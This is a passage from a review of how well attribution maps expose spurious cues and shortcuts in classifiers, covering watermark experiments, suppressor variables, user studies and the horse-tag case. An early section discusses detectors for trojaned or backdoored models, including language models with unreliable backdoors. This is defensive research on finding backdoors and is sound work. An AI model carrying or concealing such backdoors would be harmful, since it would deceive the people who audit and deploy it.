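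Some of the detectors used attribution. One team studied models that recognize malicious PDF files and trained a classifier on the attribution maps of clean and trojaned models, much as Cardozo and colleagues did. The classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.99, so at its best it almost always rated a trojaned model as more likely to be trojaned than a clean one.

Another team worked with software agents that move through a simulated world containing lava. Their detector used gradients of the agent's outputs with respect to its observations, in situations without the trigger. In the team's example, a normal agent has negative attributions that steer it away from the lava, while the trojaned agent has none. The detector's AUC was 99%, and 98% in a new set of environments without any adjustment. The explanations clearly revealed a hidden fault on trigger-free inputs, but this may have been easier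 than finding a spurious cue because the team knew which behavior would be dangerous.

Visual cues that cover the whole image are harder to detect. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) reports an AUC of 0.83 for small polygon triggers, but only 0.65 for filters that change the whole image. Cardozo and colleagues found a similar drop for noise on dSprites.

Many of the image detectors did poorly when Reese and colleagues ran them on models from other rounds of the program, although some teams' later detectors transferred better. Detection can also fail when a backdoor is less reliable. Four detectors had perfect scores on language models whose backdoors almost always worked, but on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst of the four did little better than guessing. These language-model results are about detectors in general, not attribution specifically,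 but an auditor should expect the same problem if a model relies on a cue only some of the time.

A detector trained on enough labeled models may not need explanations. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) trains linear classifiers on the weights of clean and trojaned models. Reese and colleagues also found that weight analysis can work well, especially for smaller models. So if a classifier that uses heatmaps scores highly, the heatmaps carry information about the model, but they may not be the best source of it.

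The program also had persistent false alarms from clean models that had learned spurious correlations of their own. Such an alarm is a mistake for someone looking for trojans, but it could be the discovery that the engineer with the knee X-rays needs. She would still have to find out what caused it.

### Would an auditor have the reference models?

The engineer has one network from the hospital and no obvious source of normal models to compare it with. If the hospital shared its training data, she could train 12 more networks, but the tag would be in that data, so her networks would probably rely on it too. The suspect network would then have an ordinary anomaly score because the reference models would have the same fault.

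She could instead train the reference models on data from another hospital. The tag might then stand out, but so might differences in patients, equipment and image processing, and the anomaly score can't separate the differences that matter from those that don't. Denain and Steinhardt similarly warn that a large new model would look anomalous next to older models for many harmless reasons. Reference models also get more expensive as models grow, and Reese and colleagues report that good reference sets were harder to produce for large language models.

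One way around this is to derive the reference models from the suspect model itself. Reese and colleagues describe a method that trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect model and then looks for discrepancies. It was one of the program's most successful methods with little data, but it doesn't use attribution maps. Because the researchers developed it for trojans, it is also unclear how well it would find a cue that is common in ordinary data.

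A developer who updates a model usually still has the previous version. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, use it as the reference by subtracting the old attribution scores from the new ones:

$$\Delta\phi(x) = \phi_{\text{new}}(x) - \phi_{\text{old}}(x).$$

They tried this on small classical models, such as random forests, with three standard datasets. When an update changed a setting that made no practical difference, the ten most important features stayed the same. When it changed the way the model learns, the attributions changed too, in some cases almost exactly in step with the outputs. The study has no planted cue, so it doesn't show that the method would expose one. Subtraction also hides anything the two versions have in common, so if both rely equally on a hospital tag, the difference is zero.

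*Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) compares how two image models represent images internally. Its method recovered known differences between models where existing explanation methods failed. The method has the same difficulty detecting a cue that both models use.

### Naming a cue from a single model

Other recent methods don't need reference models. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) splits the internal activity of a single image model into separate concepts and uses gradients to look for spurious ones, without labels for the cue. Suppressing concepts substantially improved accuracy on the groups of images where the model did worst, in the Waterbirds data and in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. This suggests the method can isolate cues the model uses, but an auditor would still have to work out what each concept represents.

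Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, automate that step for sound. Their procedure turns the explanations of one classifier into a short list of words:

1. It silences different parts of a recording and estimates how much each tenth of a second matters to the classifier's output.
2. It keeps the most important 10% of the recording and silences the rest.
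3. Six AI models that understand audio describe what remains.
4. A language model goes through the descriptions of 30 recordings per class and picks out five recurring sounds that distinguish the class from the others. It does this separately for each of the six models, and keeps a sound if at least three of them agree.

The researchers trained classifiers on recordings in which the target sound always came with another one, such as applause with laughter. Four of the five classifiers did significantly worse when the second sound was absent, so they had learned to rely on it. For the classifier trained on water sounds with female speech, average recall fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when the speech was absent.

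The procedure named the cue for three of the four classifiers, as "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking". For the birdsong classifier, where the cue was wind, it produced only "continuous sound", which might still lead someone to listen to the recordings. The fifth classifier, for dogs with a ticking clock, showed no sign of relying on the clock, and no clock appeared in its list. This suggests that the procedure doesn't name every background sound, though a quiet clock may also be hard for the audio models to describe.

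Bolaños and colleagues give more weight to a comparison with clean classifiers, whose lists did not include the planted cues. But the applause recordings in the clean classifiers' data contained no laughter. If the explanations came from those recordings, laughter could not have appeared in the list, whatever the classifier relied on.

An auditor would also have to deal with some misleading entries. The list for the clean applause classifier was "beep", "applause", "crowd noise" and "explosion". The researchers think the audio models mistook dense applause for an explosion and cut-off music for a beep. Crowd noise really was common (21 of the 30 recordings had crowd-related labels), and they present it as an example of an unexpected shortcut that the procedure can discover. But they did not remove the crowd noise to see whether the predictions changed, so it may just tend to occur at the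 same time as applause.

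## Attribution maps that mark cues the model does not use

When an attribution map marks the hospital tag, the engineer with the knee X-rays might conclude that her network relies on it. The map is weaker evidence for that conclusion the more often it would mark the tag even if the network ignored it.

Suppose she starts with a 10% probability that the network relies on the tag. The map marks the tag 90% of the time if the network uses it, and 80% of the time if it doesn't, simply because the tag stands out. Bayes' rule then gives

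$$P(\text{used} \mid \text{marked}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.09}{0.81} \approx 0.11.$$

Seeing the tag marked raises her probability that the model uses it from 10% to about 11%. If the map marked unused tags only 10% of the time, seeing the mark would raise that probability to 50%. These rates are made up, but they show that a method can mark nearly every cue a model uses and still provide almost no evidence that the model uses a marked cue. The map could still help by drawing her attention to a tag she had overlooked and could now test.

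Adebayo and colleagues' comparison of clean and reliant models already hinted at this problem, but a more recent experiment measures it more directly.

### Cats, dogs and a watermark

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, wanted to know whether attribution methods mark a watermark because the model learned to use it, as researchers had concluded from the well-known horse classifier. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset:

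- **Confounded.** A translucent logo with text appears on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it predicts the label.
- **Balanced.** The same watermark appears on half of the dogs and half of the cats, so it predicts nothing.
- **No watermark.** The photographs are unaltered.

For each version, they trained 25 small convolutional networks, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat. The confounded networks scored 0.92 on confounded test images but only 0.79 on balanced ones, so these networks had learned to use the watermark. The balanced networks scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test data.

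The researchers then made two copies of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps with five methods. These were Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation of SHAP), two variants of LRP, and Deconvolution, an older relative of Guided Backpropagation. They scored each map by its relative importance in the watermarked area:

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} |a_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} |a_i|},$$

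where $a_i$ is the attribution to pixel $i$, $W$ is the set of watermark pixels and $D$ is the number of pixels in the image. The watermark covers 12% of the image, so an RIW of 2 means that it gets 24% of the attribution.

For comparison, they also applied a Laplace filter, which marks edges by comparing each pixel with its four neighbors. The filter never consults a model. These are the average scores for cats with the watermark:

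| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Networks trained without the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

All five methods marked the watermark in all three settings, and they marked it most strongly in the networks trained on images without it. In test images without the watermark, the same area scored between about 1.0 and 1.25, even in the confounded networks, for which a missing watermark is evidence of a cat.

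This could easily mislead the engineer. If she tested her network on X-rays from another hospital, the maps might strongly mark that hospital's tag, even though the network could not have learned anything from it.

Across the three settings, the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% or 3%.

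The second figure somewhat understates the effect of training because it includes test images without a watermark, on which the networks differed little. Based on the published averages and standard errors, the watermark's role in training explains roughly 10% to 20% of the variation for watermarked images alone. So the maps contain some information about what the networks learned. But the engineer would see only one network's maps, and she couldn't tell whether a score of 1.9 was high without knowing that a balanced network would score about 1.7.

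### Brightness and edges

Clark and colleagues explain the result by salience, meaning that the methods respond to whatever stands out in the image. To separate the effect of brightness from that of edges, they retrained the networks on the same images with inverted color values, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less attribution when the watermark was present than when it was absent, and so did Integrated Gradients, except in the networks trained without watermarks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more attribution when the watermark was present, as did the edge filter.

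The reversal for Integrated Gradients is easy to reproduce by hand. Suppose a bright pixel has the value $x = 0.9$ and adds $0.5x$ to the output. With black as the baseline, its score is $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. After the inversion, the pixel's value is 0.1, and a network that computes the same function must use $0.5 - 0.5x$, where $x$ is now the inverted value. The score becomes $-0.5 \times 0.1 = -0.05$, which is nine times smaller in magnitude, although neither the picture nor the output has changed.

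A better baseline might therefore reduce the problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls a baseline of zero almost always wrong for images and recommends a blurred or average image instead. Clark and colleagues used the software's default settings, as many users would. But changing the baseline wouldn't help Deconvolution, which doesn't use one and seems to respond mostly to edges.

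A second experiment used lightness as the cue. The researchers took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and separated each into hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal photographs and brightened half of the vehicle photographs. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The confounded networks' AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced images, which shows that they relied heavily on lightness.

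This time, the score was the attribution to the lightness channel relative to the average of the three channels. For four of the five methods, it was higher in bright images and lower in dark ones, whatever the networks had learned. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness more attribution in both darkened and brightened images, but only for the confounded networks, which is roughly what a method should do if it tracks what a network relies on. But in the watermark experiment, it barely distinguished the confounded networks from the balanced ones.

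### Features that help without predicting the label

A map can also mark a feature that the model does use but that isn't a shortcut. This happens with suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the label but help the model remove noise from another feature.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyze a simple case with two features, which can be adapted to X-rays. Suppose disease changes the brightness of the knee by $z = +1$ and health changes it by $z = -1$. The exposure $\eta$ varies from image to image and brightens the knee and the empty corner equally:

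| X-ray | Disease, $z$ | Exposure, $\eta$ | Knee, $x_1 = z + \eta$ | Corner, $x_2 = \eta$ | Output, $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| B | −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| C | +1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| D | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The corner's brightness doesn't predict disease, since it is 3 in one sick patient and one healthy patient, and 1 in the other two. The knee's brightness isn't enough to predict it either, because it is the same in B and C. A model that subtracts the corner from the knee gets all four patients right. For X-ray A, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the knee a score of 4 and the corner a score of −3. An engineer who saw the corner marked might suspect a shortcut and try to fix a model that already worked correctly.

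Wilming and colleagues show mathematically that gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give suppressors nonzero scores. A suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature, so looking only at the highest scores doesn't reliably exclude suppressors.

Editing the image doesn't show whether the corner is a shortcut either. If the engineer changes only the corner of X-ray B from 3 to 1, the output flips from −1 to +1, which shows that the model relies on the corner. She also has to check whether the corner's brightness differs between sick and healthy patients in the data.

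*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may still use age to adjust the reading. The paper argues that attribution methods can't reliably identify confounding because they don't distinguish features associated with the label from suppressors, which, like age here, improve the prediction without being associated with the label. This is a strong objection to treating an attribution map as proof, but a weaker objection to using it as a list of things to check.

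In the cat and dog experiment, a balanced network might use the watermark's pixels to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath, so some of the attribution to the watermark could be correct. Subtraction can't be the main explanation, though, because the networks trained without watermarks had no reason to learn it, and their attribution maps marked the watermark even more strongly.

### How far the result reaches

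RIW uses absolute values, so it discards the direction of each pixel's effect. Suppose ten watermark pixels each add 1 to a confounded network's "dog" score, while in a balanced network five add 1 and five subtract 1. The watermark adds 10 to the first network's score and nothing to the second's, but the absolute values total 10 in both. A signed total might have separated the networks better, but Clark and colleagues don't report one. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026), which introduces another gradient-based method, ranks pixels both by absolute value and by positive evidence alone. However, many heatmaps show only absolute values, so the criticism applies to maps that people often use.

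The confounded networks also relied only partly on the watermark. It appeared on a fifth of the cats, so features of the animal were still useful for classification. A network that relied on the watermark completely might have produced a clearer difference. The lightness experiment partly addresses this objection, because reliance was much stronger there and most methods still followed the brightness of the image.

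Also, some of the attribution to the watermark in the networks trained without watermarks may have been correct. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 on unmarked images to 0.87 on balanced ones, so the watermark disturbed their outputs, and a map that marked it could have been showing the source of the disturbance. The balanced networks are a better control because the watermark hardly affected their performance, though it could still have changed individual outputs. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) proposes a stricter test in which some parts of the input cannot influence the output, so any attribution to them is wrong.

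The networks had only three convolutional layers, and the researchers did not test Grad-CAM or the plain input gradient. Nobody seems to have published a reply or an independent replication.

### Methods that pass a similar test

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had run a related control seven years earlier on ResNet-50s, which are much larger. They trained networks to recognize ten kinds of scene and pasted a dog into every picture of certain kinds. When only the bamboo forests had dogs, the dog helped identify the scene, and removing it lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten kinds had dogs, the dog no longer distinguished one scene from another, and removing it lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%.

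Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog closely followed this drop in accuracy. TCAV's score did too, although someone has to propose "dog" as a concept first. The other methods' attributions changed much less, and Guided Backpropagation showed the dog's outline no matter how many kinds of scene contained the dog.

In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted a picture of a dog until adding it to a scene left the network's output almost unchanged. Most methods, including Integrated Gradients, still scored the dog's region much higher in over 80% of the images. Only Grad-CAM and the input gradient did not. But in the earlier test, the input gradient hardly distinguished networks that relied on the dog from those that didn't, so only Grad-CAM did well on both.

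Grad-CAM's success may not carry over to vision transformers. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a transformer-based detector of fully AI-generated review photographs. They tested attribution maps on it by blurring the regions each map ranked highest, both in generated photographs and in real ones that AI had partly edited. A map passed if this lowered the detector's score more than blurring random regions did. Twelve of 17 maps passed on 200 edited photographs, and eight passed on 60 fully generated ones. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad passed on both, while the Grad-CAM variants and an edge filter passed on neither.

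For this detector, Integrated Gradients maps contained information that an edge filter didn't, which is evidence against the idea that such maps do little more than detect edges. But a map can pass the test by marking some regions that matter even if it also marks conspicuous ones that don't, so the test provides only weak evidence about false alarms. The result also depended on the detector. With an earlier version that called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, none of the maps beat the random one.

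*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) addresses suppressors with a method called PatternLocal. The method starts with a linear approximation of the model near one input, such as one from LIME. It then uses similar training examples to measure how each feature varies with the approximation's output. In the four X-rays above, the output's covariance is 1 with the knee and 0 with the corner, so the corner disappears from the map. A hospital tag that predicted the label should stay, because it would vary with the output.

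On images of simple shapes hidden in noise, PatternLocal generally beat the other attribution methods, but edge filters did as well or better when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise contained suppressors. Gjølbye and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs representative training data and images that line up with each other. Knee X-rays line up fairly well, but the engineer may have received only the network, without training data. The experiments didn't compare a network for which a cue was informative with one for which the same cue was uninformative, so it isn't known whether PatternLocal would pass the watermark test.

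## Studies in which people look for a cue they have not been told about

Most of the experiments so far used a program to score the maps, so they couldn't show whether a person would notice a cue and act on it. Some studies with people asked participants what the model was using, some asked whether they would trust or deploy it, and one recorded whether they made good decisions with its help. A participant can succeed at one of these and fail at another.

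### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known evidence that people can find a cue comes from the paper that introduced LIME, in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier of wolves and huskies. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a logistic regression on features from an early layer of a Google image network. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

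The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. The classifier was right on eight and misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves and huskies apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

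| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, and nobody had told the students about the snow. But snow is about as easy to find as a cue can be, because it is plainly visible, one word names it, and everyone knows it isn't part of a wolf. The choice of photographs also helped. Snow matched the prediction in all ten, and the two mistakes were the only photographs in which it didn't match the animal. Someone who didn't know about the snow could not have arranged that. The study also had no group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

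The counts also show that naming a cue is different from distrusting a model. Before the explanations, 17 students distrusted the classifier but only 12 named snow, so at least five distrusted it without naming snow. Afterwards, 25 of the 27 students named snow and three trusted the classifier, so at least one did both.

*LIMEtree* (2020) questions whether snow mattered in the husky photograph. If LIME hides a patch of snow by filling it with the patch's average color, the patch still looks like snow. However, this should make LIME underestimate the snow's effect, and the test in *LIMEtree* used a different classifier. The original classifier's behavior on the 60 photographs is better evidence of what it used.

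In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), participants studied how a biased classifier labelled images of wolves and huskies, with or without explanations, and then tried to predict its labels. Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and occlusion, which hides parts of the image, all significantly improved their predictions. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which describes the same experiment, adds that the participants were recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 30 in each condition. People predicted worse with uninformative explanations than with none, so the benefit didn't come just from having something extra to look at.

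This makes the husky result more convincing, although predicting a classifier's answers is not the same as naming its cue. But none of the attribution methods helped when participants tried to understand a classifier's mistakes on ImageNet. The husky classifier relied on one obvious cue, while mistakes on ImageNet probably have many causes.

### Crowd workers and the newsgroup headers

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested Mechanical Turk workers who weren't experts in machine learning, using the newsgroup classifier that recognized posts about atheism partly by the word "Posting". They showed the workers explanations of the original classifier side by side with explanations of a version trained after the researchers had removed many of the words that don't generalize. The original was more accurate on newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on websites about atheism and Christianity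 (57.3% against 69.0%). The workers were good at choosing the version that would do better in the real world, even though it was less accurate on newsgroup posts.

A follow-up experiment is closer to the engineer's situation, because she has no cleaned-up network for comparison. Ten workers each saw explanations of the original classifier's predictions on ten documents and marked words to delete. The researchers retrained the classifier without each worker's marked words, showed each new version to five more workers, and repeated the process. The resulting classifiers worked much better on the websites, which the workers didn't know existed.

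When a procedure chose documents whose explanations covered the most important words, the workers deleted an average of 200 words over the three rounds, compared with 157 for random documents, and the classifiers improved more.

Nobody told these workers about message headers, so they did find cues they didn't already know about. However, the task told them that some words should be removed, and "Posting" is easy to recognize as unrelated to religion. Looking at the data may not be enough to find even such an easy cue. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study whose participants missed the serious problems in the newsgroup data even after looking at many of a classifier's mistakes.

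### Dogs on planted backgrounds

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to judge models without asking them to find a cue. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported experience with machine learning. They played the role of a quality tester at a start-up that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with a model's labels and attribution maps, and rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They also chose a reason from a list or wrote their own.

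The reliant model had learned ten dog breeds from photographs in which each breed had its own planted background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. These are the ratings:

| Attribution method | Clean model: median | Clean model: mean | Reliant model: median | Reliant model: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 4 | 3.88 | 2 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3.77 | 2 | 1.98 |
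| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 2.81 | 3 | 3.05 |

The paper concludes that participants did not convincingly reject the reliant model, since some still recommended it. It also concludes that people generally fail to identify defective models from attributions and rely mainly on the predictions. This second conclusion fits the other faulty models in the study, such as one trained on random labels, whose predictions were often visibly wrong, but it fits the reliant model less well. Participants rated the reliant model lower than the clean model, by an average of 1.5 points with the input gradient and 1.8 points with SmoothGrad. For each method, most participants said that the reliant model's map did not highlight the part of the image they expected.

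The study had no group without maps, so the strange backgrounds alone may have made some participants suspicious. But the backgrounds can't explain the whole drop, because it didn't occur with Integrated Gradients. It is also unclear how many participants understood that the model was using the background. They could reject a model because a map highlighted the wrong part of a picture, without identifying the cue.

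The claim that attribution reveals the background comes from a separate test in the same paper, with birds on a sky background and dogs in a bamboo forest. The researchers compared 15 attribution methods with two ideal maps. The first assigns all attribution to the background, and similarity to it ranged from 0.44 to 0.70 for 13 methods but was below 0.08 for the other two. The second weights the background by the model's attribution map for the scene without the animal, and similarity to it ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. But the method that scored 0.98 on the second map scored only 0.075 on the first, so the apparent success depends heavily on the choice of ideal map.

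Zhou and colleagues object to both ideal maps. A model can also classify this dataset well from the animal alone, so attribution to the dog may be correct. They add that if a map separates the dog perfectly from the background, the network may be using the dog's outline.

This objection applies only to the comparison with ideal maps, because the ratings used different data. But the same doubt applies to the ten-breed model. The researchers checked that the bird and dog model could classify empty backgrounds, which it did with 97% accuracy. They report no such check for the ten-breed model, so it isn't clear how bad a model the participants were asked to reject.

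### Blinded and informed participants

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues added a control group that saw only the model's predictions. It also told some participants explicitly about possible spurious cues and left the others blinded. The 200 participants ranged from 30 machine learning researchers to 52 people with no familiarity with the subject, and about half had trained a model before. They rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, again from 1 to 5, with the help of SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores for chosen concepts, or the most influential training images. These are the median ratings:

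| Explanation | Clean model, blinded | Clean model, informed | Reliant model, blinded | Reliant model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Blinded participants with SmoothGrad gave the model that relied on the spurious cue a 3, compared with a 4 in the control group, and the paper reports the difference as statistically significant. So the maps made people more hesitant, but a 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. Only informed participants with TCAV rated it as low as 2.

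With SmoothGrad, people who knew about possible cues gave the reliant model the same median rating as people who didn't, so ignorance of the cue can't be the only obstacle. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that explanations can identify a visible cue if the practitioner already knows about it. The informed control group rated the reliant model higher than the clean one, so a one-point difference between medians is weak evidence by itself.

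Medians can also hide whether anyone spotted the cue, which is what matters most to an audit. If five participants give the ratings 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 because two of them spotted the tag, the median is 3, the same as if all five had been unsure. An audit needs only one person to name the tag, because the engineer can then test it. If five independent reviewers each had a 20% chance of spotting the tag, there would be a 67% chance that at least one of them did.

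A rating of 3 might mean that a participant saw a suspicious tag, or only that the heatmap looked noisy. Participants gave reasons for their ratings, which could have shown which they meant, but the paper doesn't report them.

The paper also doesn't specify which images the participants saw. Its appendix has examples for the tag and stripes cues, in which models that rely on the cue are shown with both dogs that have it and dogs that don't. If the participants saw a similar mixture, each median combines two very different tasks. It is also unclear whether the TCAV chart included the planted cue. If it did, it would have revealed the cue to participants who weren't supposed to know about it.

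### Clinicians and a model that used age

People who know the subject might do better. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. This policy depends on clinicians noticing when the logic is bad.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption in a randomized study published in *JAMA* in 2023 (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They worked in 13 states, and each saw six AI predictions, according to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). The cases were real patients with respiratory failure, and a model rated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary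 disease. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the chest X-rays.

Without help, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The researchers also included deliberately biased models. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older, and its heatmaps marked signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

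A clinician would have to infer "age" from "bones" to name the cue. Bones are an odd place to look for pneumonia, so she could be suspicious without naming it, but some clinicians accepted the diagnosis anyway.

This is strong evidence against relying on clinicians to catch a biased model while they treat patients, but weaker evidence about audits, because the clinicians had to diagnose one patient at a time, while an auditor could look at hundreds of maps and see the bones marked repeatedly. A clinician might also have distrusted the heatmap but still let the model's rating influence the diagnosis, and we couldn't tell this from the accuracy figures.

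Heatmaps may add little to clinical decisions even when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both the predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The increase from adding the maps was not statistically significant.

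### Expertise, visibility and the question asked

Expertise doesn't explain why some of these studies had better results than others. Crowd workers with no background in machine learning improved the newsgroup classifier, but heatmaps did not protect clinicians with years of medical training.

The visibility of the cue probably matters more. Snow and header words are easy to see and to dismiss as irrelevant. *Two4Two* (2021) tested subtler cues on 30 participants, who saw artificial pictures and explanations made of example images instead of attribution maps. Only 43% identified a planted color bias and 47% a rotation bias, although 83% correctly confirmed that the model used the arm position. Of the same participants, 83% and 90% correctly rejected two patterns that the model did not use. They were apparently judging patterns that the researchers had listed, so finding the same biases without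 a list would presumably be harder. The nine students who searched movie reviews for planted words succeeded less than half the time, even with the best explanations and a hint about the kind of cue.

Whether participants report a cue may depend as much on the question they are asked as on the cue itself. Students in the husky study had to say how the classifier told the animals apart, which prompts people to look for a cue. Participants in both dog-breed studies had to give an overall recommendation, so they could notice something odd and still decide that the model was good enough. But the studies also used different cues, explanations and participants, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference in results is due to the question.

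In a closer test of the engineer's problem, blinded participants would see a random sample of inputs, one group with attribution maps and one without, and write down what they think the model relies on. The test would also include clean models, to count how often people name a cue that the model doesn't use. None of these studies does all of this.

Nobody seems to have published such a test in 2025 or 2026 either. Newer user studies tend to measure how much people like the maps. In *AIM* (2025), 107 participants compared Grad-CAM maps from an ordinary network with maps from a network trained to focus on relevant parts of the image, and preferred those from the trained-to-focus network in 70.7% of 2,675 comparisons. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate whether maps gave them enough information and made them trust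 the classification.

Such ratings could even favor the wrong map. If a network relies on a hospital tag, raters may find a map that covers the knee more trustworthy than one that correctly marks the tag.

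## Unplanned cues found in real datasets

Nobody planted the cues in a real dataset, so finding one there comes closest to what an audit needs. The wolf classifier doesn't count because its creators picked the snowy photographs themselves. For genuine discoveries, it matters whether the researchers first suspected the cue after seeing attribution maps or only used the maps to confirm an existing suspicion.

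### The horse watermark

The best-known case began when Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared how much two image classifiers relied on context, meaning an object's surroundings. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. One classifier was a deep neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes local patterns such as edges and feeds the summary to a linear model.

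The Fisher vector classifier and the network scored almost the same on horses, with average precisions of 80.45% and 81.60%. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images with a horse above the rest. On sheep, the network was ahead by about 24 points, so a developer reading these scores would have had more reason to worry about sheep than about horses.

In horse images, the network's LRP heatmap marked the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's marked almost nothing except the bottom left corner. The researchers looked closely at that corner and found a copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues later reported that about 20% of the horse images had such a tag. The benchmark had been in wide use for years, and apparently nobody had noticed the tags.

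In this case attribution did raise the suspicion. The researchers expected to find some reliance on context, such as water around boats, but nothing suggests that they had a copyright tag in mind. They were also fairly lucky, because the cue was legible text in roughly the same place each time and was common enough to appear in most small samples of horse images. They could also compare the odd heatmap with one from a second classifier, which an auditor may not have.

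In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) edited images to show that the classifier relied on the tag. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, but the network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier called it a horse.

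The edits are essential because Clark and colleagues found in 2026 that several methods, including two variants of LRP, mark a watermark even when the network's training images had none. The neural network's heatmaps did leave the horse tag unmarked, but the horse-tag study used different LRP rules for the two classifiers, so the comparison isn't a proper control.

### Reviewing groups of heatmaps

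Nobody can read thousands of heatmaps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups. For each class, it works as follows:

1. It computes an LRP heatmap for every image and shrinks it to a small grid, usually 20 by 20 cells.
2. It links each heatmap to the $k$ heatmaps most similar to it, with $k = \log n$ for $n$ images. The entry $w_{ij}$ of a matrix $W$ is 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise.
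3. It computes the eigenvalues of the matrix $L = D - W$ (in practice, a normalized version), where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the number of links of each heatmap.
4. A person looks at the groups that the eigenvalues reveal.

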